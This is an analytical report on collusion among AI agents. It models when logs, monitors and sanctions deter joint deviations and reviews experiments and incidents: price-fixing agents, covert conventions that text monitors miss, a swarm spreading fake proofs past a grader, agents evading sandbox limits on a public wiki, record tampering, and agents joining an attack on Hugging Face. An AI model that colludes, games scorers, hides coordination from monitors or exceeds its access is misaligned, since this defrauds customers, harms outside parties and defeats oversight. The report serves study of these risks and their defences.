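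What agents write to themselves is no better a guide to their behaviour than their messages are. GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46 per cent of its responses in the pricing market and matched a forced price cut in full, but it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. Several open models also wrote about price wars, in up to 16 per cent of their responses, but did not retaliate.

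### What messages add to training and incentives

The approval game leaves almost nothing for a message to settle, because the reward already favours the same violation for both agents. The three-agent game leaves more. Suppose all three agents have learned that two of them can gain by switching to B. If they all act on this, each gets 3. If each chooses B independently with the same probability $q$, exactly two do so with probability

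$$3q^2(1-q),$$

which is never more than 4/9. Shared training can give agents the idea of a deviation, but identical agents that choose independently can't reliably pick which two should carry it out. One private offer can, and the agent that receives it needs only a little more than 25 per cent confidence in its partner to go along.

Messages can also supply information that changes from moment to moment. In Liar's Bar, partners knew from the secret hint whom to spare, but they could learn what the other was holding only through a message. If an operator removed the channel, such coordination would probably become less profitable but not end. Removing the channel would have even less effect on two pricing agents that each keep prices high because of their training.

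The evidence is thinnest on whether messages help agents punish a partner that breaks a deal. Tran and Yu tested this only with traders that may have had no profits to protect. The partners in Liar's Bar did have gains to protect, but they never faced a forced betrayal. Researchers could combine the two methods by copying a game of Liar's Bar just after two partners have agreed on a pact, making one challenge the other, and checking whether the victim retaliates more often when the secret channel stays open.

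## Does a log change what trained agents do?

An operator that doesn't want to remove a channel between agents can log its messages instead. The log usually comes too late to help agent 3 in the round when the other two switch to B. But if the three agents meet again, the pair may lose more after someone reads the log than it gained from the deal.

### When exposure deters rational agents

Suppose the three agents play their game repeatedly and have agreed on all-A. After each round, someone reads the log and, if two agents have made a private deal, discovers it with probability $q$. The reader then tells all three agents, and they choose B from then on. The log adds information only if agent 3 has no other way to discover the deal. In the game as it stands, a payoff of 0 would reveal the deal, so payoffs must either arrive late or also vary for reasons unrelated to deals.

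Each member of the pair gets 8 instead of 6 in the round of the deal, a gain of 2. After a discovery, it gets 3 instead of 6 in every later round. Let the discount factor $\delta$ be the value today of one unit of payoff in the next round. The later losses add up to $3\delta + 3\delta^2 + \dots = 3\delta/(1-\delta)$, so the deal doesn't pay if

$$q\,\frac{3\delta}{1-\delta} \ge 2, \quad \text{that is,} \quad \frac{q\delta}{1-\delta} \ge \frac{2}{3}.$$

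A reader who discovers every deal deters agents whose discount factor $\delta$ is at least 0.4. If the reader discovers only half of the deals, $\delta$ must be at least about 0.57. Very patient agents need little supervision: at $\delta = 0.9$, a 7.4 per cent chance of discovery is enough. The condition is the same for a pair that plans to repeat the deal until someone finds it.

Delay makes deterrence harder. If the reader always discovers the deal but only after $k$ rounds, the pair gains 2 in each of those rounds, and the condition becomes $\delta^k \ge 0.4$. With a delay of ten rounds, $\delta$ must be at least 0.91.

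The threat is also open to doubt. Every agent gets only 3 at all-B, so once punishment begins, all three would rather forgive the pair and go back to A. If the pair expects forgiveness after one round, it expects to lose only $3q\delta$. That loss still deters the pair if the reader finds every deal and $\delta$ is at least 2/3, but if the reader finds only half of the deals, no value of $\delta$ is high enough.

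Kivinen and Kuzmics (2025), in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, study the same weakness in a long relationship between an expert and a decision-maker. The decision-maker can threaten never to listen again after a lie, but both would lose if it carried out the threat. The paper therefore applies a test from Farrell and Maskin (1989), which an agreement fails if the players can reach a point where all of them would prefer to restart from some other point in the same agreement. All-A backed by the threat of permanent all-B fails this test. In the paper's model, the decision-maker can't get close to its best payoff with an agreement that passes, even though each side sees the other's full strategy after every round, which is more than any log would record. The decision-maker has to compromise, for example by acting on truthful advice in a way that partly suits the expert.

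Cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can pass the test, and a punishment that benefits the victim might do the same for the three agents. After a discovery, agents 1 and 2 could take turns staying at A while the other joins agent 3 on B. Agent 3 would get 8 a round and have no reason to forgive them, while agents 1 and 2 would average 4 each. The agent on A gets 0 that round, though switching to B would give it 3. It will stay if $\delta$ is at least 0.6 and it would have to repeat its turn after refusing.

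### Four ways a log can reach a trained agent

The rational agents in these calculations know that the log exists and what will happen if someone reads it. A trained agent knows this only if its training or its input conveys it. Its behaviour is a rule

$$\pi_\theta(a \mid o),$$

which gives the probability of each action $a$ when the agent has read $o$. Here $o$ includes the prompt, the messages and any memory, and $\theta$ stands for the numbers that training has set. A log can make a difference in four ways.

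1. Other agents read it before they act. For them it is then a public channel, and it can protect them as public talk did in Berlin, provided they have learned what the messages predict.
2. The designer uses it to calculate rewards during training, which changes $\theta$.
3. The prompt mentions it, which changes $o$.
4. Operators act on it later, for example by fining an agent, restricting its channel or replacing it. An agent that stays in place changes its behaviour only once the consequence shows up in its input or its training.

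A log that does none of these changes neither $\theta$ nor $o$, so the agent chooses every action with the same probability as before. This conclusion comes from reasoning about how trained agents work, not from an experiment, but the experiments in earlier sections are consistent with it. For example, Nakamura and colleagues could read the secret channel they gave to pairs of agents, and many pairs still used it to scheme. The researchers didn't compare a recorded channel with an unrecorded one, however.

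A language model may have learned from its training text that companies often record what AI systems do, and it may write more cautiously as a result. It would then be just as cautious on a channel that nobody records.

### Telling agents that someone is watching

Mentioning a log in the prompt takes only one extra sentence, so it is easy to test. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), a position paper, reports such a test with two copies of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, setting prices for competing firms. The copies couldn't send messages, but each saw both firms' past prices. Each unit cost $1 to make, the competitive price was about $1.47, and the monopoly price was about $1.93. Each condition had 20 runs of 300 periods, and every run started near the competitive price.

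The researchers measured collusion by the profit gain,

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar\pi - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N},$$

where $\bar\pi$ is the average profit per firm, $\pi^N$ the competitive profit and $\pi^M$ the monopoly profit. The gain is 0 under full competition and 1 under a perfect cartel. The extra sentence told each agent that the government was monitoring its behaviour, its thoughts or both, to make sure it wasn't colluding. "Thoughts" meant the reasoning that the model writes before it names a price.

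| Notice in the prompt | Goal: maximise profit | Same goal, with a hint to cooperate | Same goal, with an order to collude |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| Behaviour monitored | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| Thoughts monitored | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| Both monitored | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.59 |

The paper calls the reductions marginal. The 95 per cent intervals extend 0.10 to 0.23 on either side of these figures, so even the fall from 0.44 to 0.28 could be chance. The combined notice looks slightly more effective when measured by prices. When the agents' goal was simply to maximise profit, it lowered the average price from 1.67 to 1.57, removing about half the excess over the competitive price.

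Collusion rose in one case, from 0.32 to 0.62, when agents with a hint to cooperate also received a notice that the government was monitoring their thoughts. A rise of that size is hard to attribute to chance, even as one of nine comparisons, but it is also hard to explain. The notice mentions collusion, which may have reinforced the hint, but the combined notice mentions it too, and collusion stayed at 0.32 with that notice.

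These results may reflect the use of a small model more than the effect of monitoring. When instructed to avoid collusion, the same model raised its average price from 1.67 to 1.90, while the profit gain fell to 0.19. Given the same instruction, GPT-5.4 lowered its price from 1.55 to 1.47, almost exactly the competitive level. The researchers tested the monitoring notices only on the small model, so we don't know how a stronger one would respond.

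### Warnings backed by sanctions

Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, combined a warning with a real penalty. Five sellers and five buyers, all running on GPT-4.1, traded metal in lots for 30 rounds. Each lot cost a seller 80 and was worth 100 to a buyer, and Agrawal and colleagues took 90 as the competitive price. The sellers could write to each other every round.

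Under oversight, the prompt warned sellers that the exchange was monitoring their messages and would revoke the licence of anyone it caught colluding. Another model scored the messages. If it found strong signs of collusion, all sellers were limited to five characters per message for the rest of the session. In some sessions the sellers also got a message from their chief executive, who threatened to decommission them if they did not keep healthy profit margins.

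| Condition | Average trade price |
|---|---|
| No messages between sellers | 87.71 |
| Messages | 90.52 |
| Messages and oversight | 86.24 |
| Messages and pressure for profit | 96.26 |
| Messages, pressure for profit and oversight | 96.16 |

The warning alone seems to have had little effect. Sellers openly discussed their prices at first despite it, and they coordinated less after the restriction took effect, although some kept trying within the five-character limit. The price under oversight was also close to the price without any messages, which is consistent with the penalty working mainly by limiting communication. But every seller under oversight faced both the warning and the penalty, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

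Oversight made no visible difference once the chief executive demanded profit. The prompt then contained two threats, and the sellers set prices in line with the one about margins. A rational agent would weigh how likely and how severe each threat was, but the prompt gave the sellers little information for judging either.

The best evidence for acting on a record comes from *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026). It studies a market in which two firms repeatedly choose how much of several goods to produce and can collude by dividing the goods between them. The study ran this market 90 times under each of three regimes, with six combinations of language models. The first regime had no restraints, and the second added a written ban on collusion to the prompt. In the third, a program looked for signs of coordination in the public market results, applied sanctions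 from a published set of rules, and recorded its actions in an append-only log.

Severe collusion occurred in 50 per cent of the runs without restraints and 5.6 per cent of those with sanctions. The written ban did not reliably reduce it. The experiment therefore shows that enforcement can work where a ban fails. But the log was only one part of the third regime, and the program drew its evidence from market results, not from messages. No version kept the log without the sanctions, so the experiment does not show whether a log alone changes what agents do.

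Weak sanctions have much less effect. In the position paper's pricing market, another copy of the model also acted as a warden that fined the firms. Across six comparisons, with two or three firms and different prompts, the profit gain fell in three and rose in three. The warden had instructions to fine as little as possible, and its fines took only about 3 to 5 per cent of profits. Two firms with the plain profit goal were earning about 23 per cent more than the competitive level before any fines, so a penalty that small would not deter a rational firm either.

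### Using the log in training

A designer can also deduct a penalty $\lambda$ from an agent's reward whenever a reader of the log flags a private deal. In the three-agent game, switching to B with a partner then earns $8 - q\lambda$ on average, compared with 6 at all-A. Training discourages the deal if

$$q\lambda > 2.$$

The discount factor no longer matters because the penalty arrives together with the reward. The threat to play B in later rounds works less well, because a learner that updates only on its immediate payoff, like the sender that Calvano and colleagues studied, never connects the deal with the losses that follow. It behaves as if $\delta$ were 0, so the threat doesn't deter it, however likely discovery is.

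Luo and colleagues' retrained model almost entirely stopped approving unread work, so a reward of this general kind can be effective. But that reward depended on an action that is easy to check. A penalty for suspicious messages is riskier, because an agent can avoid it by giving up the deal or by writing about it differently. If new wording cuts the chance of discovery from 0.5 to 0.1, the penalty has to rise from 4 to 20 to have the same effect. Agrawal and colleagues cite earlier work which found that optimisation pressure can encourage subtler collusion.

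A penalty can't affect a deal that the agents never try, but they retain what they learn from penalties whether or not anyone still keeps the log.

### What a log reader can infer

Penalties, fines and threats all depend on $q$, which depends on how well a reader can tell a deal from ordinary business. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes monitoring, or watching actions, messages or logs for warning signs, from auditing, a deeper examination afterwards that can supply evidence for a penalty. Human regulators check behavior as well as words. In electricity markets, for example, they screen bids and prices for signs that suppliers are holding back capacity together.

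Market results can mislead a reader too, even when prices aren't high. Tran and Yu warn that ordinary prices don't prove that a trading system is safe. They also point out that designers can learn from a published audit what an auditor would look for.

A log of the agents' reasoning may not show whether they are colluding. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* describes an experiment in which researchers altered the small model's internal activity while it was writing, to push it towards competition or collusion. The profit gain ranged from 0.01 to 0.78, but a copy of the model that read the reasoning put the probability of collusion between 32 and 34 per cent throughout. Six other models used as judges also failed to track the change. This intervention is artificial and may separate reasoning from behaviour more than ordinary training does. When the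 prompt instead ordered the agents to collude, the average suspicion score for their reasoning rose from 3.4 to 6.4 out of 10.

Messages are harder to judge if two agents share a secret convention, because an outsider sees only ordinary remarks. *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, 2026) looks for the effect on the listener instead. The test rewords one message in the suspected partner's prompt without changing the message's meaning, and runs the prompt again. It then does the same with an outsider, a fresh copy of the model that has the partner's role and the public history but none of the partner's private instructions or notes. An honest listener should respond to a message's meaning, so if the new wording changes the partner's action but not the outsider's, the two agents probably share something the outsider lacks.

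Denamganaï measures each listener's reaction by the total variation distance between its actions before and after the rewording,

$$\mathrm{TV}(p, p') = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a |p(a) - p'(a)|.$$

For example, suppose a seller holds its price in 80 per cent of replies to the original message and 30 per cent of replies to the reworded one, and lowers it in the rest. The distance is then 0.5. The test score is the partner's distance minus the outsider's, corrected for random variation in each one's replies.

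The trial used a smaller version of Agrawal and colleagues' market, with three sellers, three buyers and ten markets of each kind. Denamganaï also asked Claude Haiku 5.5 to judge from the messages alone whether each market contained collusion, once using the suspected sender's messages and once using all the sellers' messages.

| Type of market | Test score | Flagged from the sender's messages | Flagged from all messages |
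|---|---|---|---|
| No collusion | −0.02 | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Pair shares a reward, neutral messages | −0.01 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Pair shares a reward, sender states its plan openly | −0.10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Pair shares a reward and a secret convention | 0.59 | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Secret convention and openly stated plan | 0.48 to 0.53 | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The replay test picked out the two types of market with a secret convention, and neither text monitor did. The monitor that read only the sender's messages missed every case. The one that read everything flagged nearly all the markets where nobody had instructed the sellers to collude, because the other sellers often talked openly about minimum prices. Some of those alarms may have been justified, since sellers can collude without being instructed to.

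Indirect wording is a more general problem for text monitors. Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Else Is In?* that language-model observers tend to punish indirect proposals less than direct ones, although the intended partners still understand them.

The replay test has limits, most of which Denamganaï states. The trial covered one kind of market and one model, the convention came from an instruction, and the pair had no information about the test. The test can't detect collusion through a shared reward, or a convention that works through the meaning of a message. If the agents had picked up a convention in training, the outsider would have picked it up too, and the score would shrink. Each score also pools 40 replayed decisions from ten markets, so the trial doesn't show that the test could establish what one pair did in one market. The test also needs the agents' full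 prompts, which many logs don't contain.

False alarms matter for deterrence as much as missed deals do. Suppose the reader reports a deal with probability $f$ after a round in which there was none, and the agents go to all-B all the same. Agents that keep to A then have less to lose, and the condition for deterrence becomes

$$\frac{3\delta(q-f)}{1-\delta+\delta f} \ge 2.$$

If $q$ is no larger than $f$, a monitor cannot deter agents, however patient they are. Neither text monitor would have deterred the pair with the secret convention, because one never flagged it and the other flagged fewer of its markets than of the innocent ones. A much better monitor, with $q = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$, would deter agents with a discount factor of about 0.48 or more. But agents that made no deals would still end up at all-B after ten rounds on average.

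## Do open message boards restrain or spread joint deviations?

On an open message board, agents read one another's messages directly rather than relying on a monitor. An agent that would lose from a joint deviation can see the plan and object, or protect itself as agent 3 could on a public channel. But agents that want to deviate can use the board to find partners, learn a method and check that the partners do their part.

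Both effects grow with the size of the board. Suppose each reader has a 5 per cent chance of being willing to join a deviation. An agent that makes private offers needs about 20 of them to find one partner, and any agent that refuses may report it. A single post to 99 readers finds at least one willing partner with probability

$$1 - 0.95^{99} \approx 0.99.$$

If another 5 per cent of readers would object, the post is just as likely to reach an objector. A large board will therefore almost certainly have both, and the outcome depends on what the objectors can do and how quickly.

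### Published prices and secret discounts

Firms provide the best-known example of openness helping the wrong side. In 1993 the Danish antitrust authority decided to collect and publish the prices that individual firms actually charged for two grades of ready-mixed concrete in three regions. Published prices help buyers compare suppliers, which should push prices down. Instead, average prices for the reported grades rose by 15 to 20 per cent within a year of the first publication, according to Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997), in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?*

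Albaek and colleagues found that higher demand for concrete from a business upturn and shortages of capacity explained little of the price rise. They concluded that publication had allowed the firms to compete less intensely. Evidence from one price rise in one industry can't rule out every other cause, but a simple model shows why their explanation is plausible.

Suppose each firm earns 10 per period while all of them keep prices high, 6 once they compete, and 14 in a period when it secretly gives discounts. Its rivals notice the discounts with probability $q$ and then compete for good. A discount gains the firm 4 at once and costs it 4 in every period after discovery, so with discount factor $\delta$ high prices last if

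$$q\,\frac{4\delta}{1-\delta} \ge 4, \quad \text{that is,} \quad \delta \ge \frac{1}{1+q}.$$

If rivals notice one discount in ten, $\delta$ must be at least 0.91. If publication reveals every discount, 0.5 is enough. The same kind of calculation showed how a log could deter a private deal among the three agents. The log protected an agreement that was good for all of them, but here publication helps sellers maintain an agreement that makes customers pay more.

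Published prices record what firms did, whereas a firm's own claim to have kept its price high is cheap talk. Yet Yu Awaya and Vijay Krishna showed in *On Communication and Collusion* (2016) that unverifiable messages can also sustain collusion. In their model, firms can't see each other's prices. Each sees only its own sales, which depend partly on chance, and the firms report their sales to each other. Their sales move together when their prices are equal, but less closely after one firm secretly cuts its price. A cheating firm therefore can't predict its rival's report well enough to match it, and a mismatch starts a price war.

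To continue the example, suppose sales are either high or low, and the two firms' reports match 90 per cent of the time at equal prices but only half the time after a secret cut. A price war then follows cheating with probability $q = 0.5$ and honest play with probability $f = 0.1$, and high prices last if

$$\delta \ge \frac{1}{1+q-2f} \approx 0.77.$$

If firms can't infer anything about a rival's price from their own sales, they could not sustain high prices without the reports, however patient they were. Firms that have kept their prices high also have a reason to report honestly, because their own sales are the best guide to what the rival will report. In *Tacit Collusion in Oligopoly*, Green, Marshall and Marx (2013) give examples of markets where firms can reach collusive profits without communicating and markets where they would have to communicate.

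### How a cheat spread among 100 agents

Google DeepMind's *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (2026) describes an experiment in which openness both restrained and spread joint deviations. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to prove 71 mathematical conjectures in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. They had a public board, direct messages and a shared library that stored every proof the automatic grader accepted. The prompt warned that the grader would detect cheating and give no credit for it. Each problem closed as soon as one agent had an accepted proof.

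In the first 57 minutes, the agents solved 37 problems. One agent then found a flaw that allowed fake proofs to pass. Other agents came across the fakes while browsing the library for ideas, and some copied the method. Within 27 minutes, fake proofs had closed the remaining 34 problems.

| Group | Share of agents | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9% | Ignored the rule and cheated |
| Converts | 5% | Refused at first, then cheated |
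| Whistleblowers | 24% | Refused to cheat and protested |
| Unaware | 62% | Kept working on real proofs |

The library spread a method that each agent could benefit from alone, much as the reward in the approval game led agents separately to accept unread work. It also gave the agents evidence about enforcement. After seeing that fake proofs had no consequences, one agent that adopted the method decided that the warning "now appears to be a bluff".

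An agent can draw that inference very quickly. Suppose it is 90 per cent sure that the grader rejects nine fakes out of ten, and otherwise expects it to reject none. If the agent sees two fakes accepted, its confidence in the warning falls to about 8 per cent. But the library contained only accepted proofs, so an agent reading it couldn't tell how many fakes the grader had rejected. The agents that switched to faking may have been more confident than their evidence justified, although they turned out to be right. Waiting also put agents at a disadvantage, because each fake left fewer problems for those still working honestly.

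Agents who objected to the cheating used the same channels. One agent read the library, worked out what had happened and privately warned three others. Another tested the flaw, chose not to use it, posted a public warning, filed a bug report and quit. Others staged a boycott or demanded that the organisers cancel the cheats' credit and reopen the problems. Several agents, including some that had cheated, suggested repairs to the grader.

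None of this stopped the cheating. The complaints went to a feedback address that nobody monitored during the run, and the agents could not dispute a proof, remove it from the library or penalise its author. The public warning quoted in *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) also came too late, since according to it all the problems had already been solved.

According to the technology site tbreak, the paper calls this "a failure of institutional design, not of normative capacity". That reading has some support. The 24 whistleblowers outnumbered the 14 cheats, so a rule that let a few agents suspend a disputed proof might have slowed the spread. But the cheats could have used the same rule against honest proofs, so somebody would still have had to settle the disputes.

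### Posts on a German wiki

Unlike DeepMind's agents, which had official channels, the agents in *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (September 2026) found their own. The researchers' summary, quoted by Clark, describes 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents were supposed to look up information on the web without writing anything there, but they posted to DseWiki, a largely dormant German-language site for programmers. They asked for answers, pooled results and shared ways around their restrictions. The researchers conclude that agents used one another's work to cheat on their task.

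The shared answers were fairly credible, because no agent gained by posting a wrong one unless the agents were competing for a limited number of passes. The agents' identities were less certain. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) counts 3,700 self-given names over six weeks, but an agent can use several names or share one with other agents. The claim to be from OpenAI was also unverified until the company acknowledged the incident.

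Ars Technica also describes posts about how to impersonate the site's moderators. An agent can often check a posted answer, but it obeys a moderator's warning because of who sent it. If half of all such warnings are fake, agents have lost most of their reason to obey the real ones. Impersonation can therefore weaken messages that restrain agents more than messages that help them cheat. Posts about impersonation are weaker evidence of this harm than successful impersonations would be.

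Anyone could have read the wiki, but for weeks hardly anyone outside the group seems to have noticed the posts. Reuters reports that Sydney Von Arx, who heads the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd found them in late August while searching the internet for unauthorised agent activity. OpenAI had learned of the activity earlier. The number of posts fell sharply a day later, and the researchers think OpenAI probably intervened. Everyone else read the wiki only after the agents had acted, so for them it worked more like a log than a public channel.

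An OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the activity had nothing to do with the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and so didn't belong in reports on it. The spokesperson added that OpenAI had acted in good faith and disclosed relevant incidents. OpenAI later acknowledged what it called the "wiki incident" and said it was working on a framework for when and how to share such cases. Fortune (2026) reports that Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, asked whether the company had deliberately stonewalled Congress.

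The agents also met on sites other than the wiki. Two days later, Fortune (2026) reported that agents had reached 12 more websites, with activity both before and after the period the researchers first described. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers kept finding new sites.

### The board behind the Hugging Face attack

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of a different board, which METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes in much more detail. METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the messages and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions.

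OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must use a specified weakness to break into a program. It meant to keep them isolated from one another. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed, and they began looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had set up themselves, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Most were trying to find out how the scorer worked.

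| Content | Number, 7–13 July |
|---|---|
| Information or ideas | 37,386 |
| Questions or requests | 19,261 |
| Results | 6,716 |
| Files | 5,161 |
| Coordination | 3,810 |
| Automated reports | 3,115 |

The agents acted on what they read. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90 per cent quickly joined in, though some may have taken part only briefly. METR had a language model label the motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, allowing several motives for each. The model labelled 97 as interested in the scorer, 25 as directly assigned by another agent, and 21 as wanting to help peers. Nobody checked these labels in detail, but they suggest that most agents joined because they expected to find something useful, and needed little persuasion from their peers.

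In some messages, agents tried to recruit others for experiments that would probably make the volunteer fail its own task but would help the rest learn something about the scorer. Recruiters looked for agents that had little of their budget left or believed their score was already lost. Such an agent gives up very little by volunteering, so its promise to do so is more believable, but its own score still gives it no reason to go through with the experiment.

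One agent promised to run an experiment and then tried to delay it by two hours. A peer urged it to keep its promise, arguing that it had nothing to lose and that the result would help hundreds of others. The agent decided to go ahead, but METR did not confirm that it ran the experiment. The peer threatened no penalty, so this was persuasion rather than enforcement. Another agent had proposed a similar experiment but cancelled its own attempt minutes before submitting its task because it judged the risk too high. An OpenAI researcher noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. That would fit the training view, but METR didn't investigate it.

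Agents could also post on the board under each other's names. On 13 July, one did so by accident and set off an action nobody wanted. Agents then began to sign important messages cryptographically, so readers could check that each came from whoever had first claimed the name. At least 19 agents published keys, and they sent 429 signed messages. A signature doesn't show that the sender is honest, and at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking it.

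Objections occasionally worked. One agent wanted to email a researcher for access to a dataset and asked the board to approve or veto the email. Another vetoed it as social engineering, and the first agent dropped the idea. But a different agent waited only about 40 seconds for a veto before going ahead with a riskier plan. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, yet this rarely changed what they did. One continued after noting that its task was impossible and that its peers were already taking part. Only three to six agents considered telling a human, and none did.

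These findings depend heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR used to read most of the transcripts even though agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. METR warns that the model made errors and says it could not rule out deliberate deception.

On 4 July, heavy use by agents caused an outage in the software that supplied them with code packages, and OpenAI began a security investigation the next day. On 6 July it switched to a fresh copy of the software, which erased an earlier board where agents had been leaving messages. The new tests began on 7 July, and by the evening of 8 July agents had set up two more boards. After the attack, OpenAI deactivated the research model that had run about 95 per cent of the agents involved, and gave METR transcripts and access to its researchers.

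### Should agents have an official channel?

The DeepMind paper recommends that developers give agents open channels that both people and other agents can audit. OpenAI's agents set up new boards quickly, which supports part of this advice because it suggests that erasing one board achieves little while agents can still make another. But their speed doesn't show that agents with an official channel would stop using hidden ones. In the experiment by Abbink and colleagues, the partners kept using their private chat even when they also had a public one.

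The Next Web concludes from the paper that cutting off communication would have removed the audit without preventing the cheating. This is partly right, because the agent that found the flaw could have kept using it alone. But other agents learned the method from the library, and those that resisted at first but later cheated did so after seeing what it contained. Measuring how much of the cheating the library caused would require a comparison run without it.

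The paper also contrasts its whistleblowers with the lack of dissent on hidden boards. Openness may have encouraged the protests, but the agents' interests could also explain the difference. A fake proof took a problem away from every honest agent in DeepMind's swarm. On the board at OpenAI, a working cheat would have helped nearly everyone who read about it, and Hugging Face and the people running the test were not on it to object. The monopoly in the experiment by Möllers and colleagues was similar, because the customers who would have paid for it were outside the chat. The models and tasks also differed, so the contrast can't isolate the effect of openness. DeepMind's four groups reappeared in repeated runs, but those runs can't show whether other models would behave the same way.

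Having many honest agents is not enough to prevent cheating either. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a Cooperative AI Foundation post, Anderson observes that the safety properties of individual agents often don't carry over to groups. In DeepMind's swarm, 86 of the 100 agents never cheated, yet fake proofs still closed every remaining problem.

An audit also needs records that the agents can't alter. At least 20 per cent of the agents in METR's transcripts showed a clear interest in tampering with their own records, because they believed the scorer would read them. They had good reason to expect scrutiny, and expecting it led them to look for ways to hide their cheating instead of stopping.

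The auditor must also be able to act in time. DeepMind's agents submitted 34 fake proofs in 27 minutes, about one every 48 seconds. A person reading the board could hardly have judged each proof that quickly, but they could have paused the grader after the first credible complaint.
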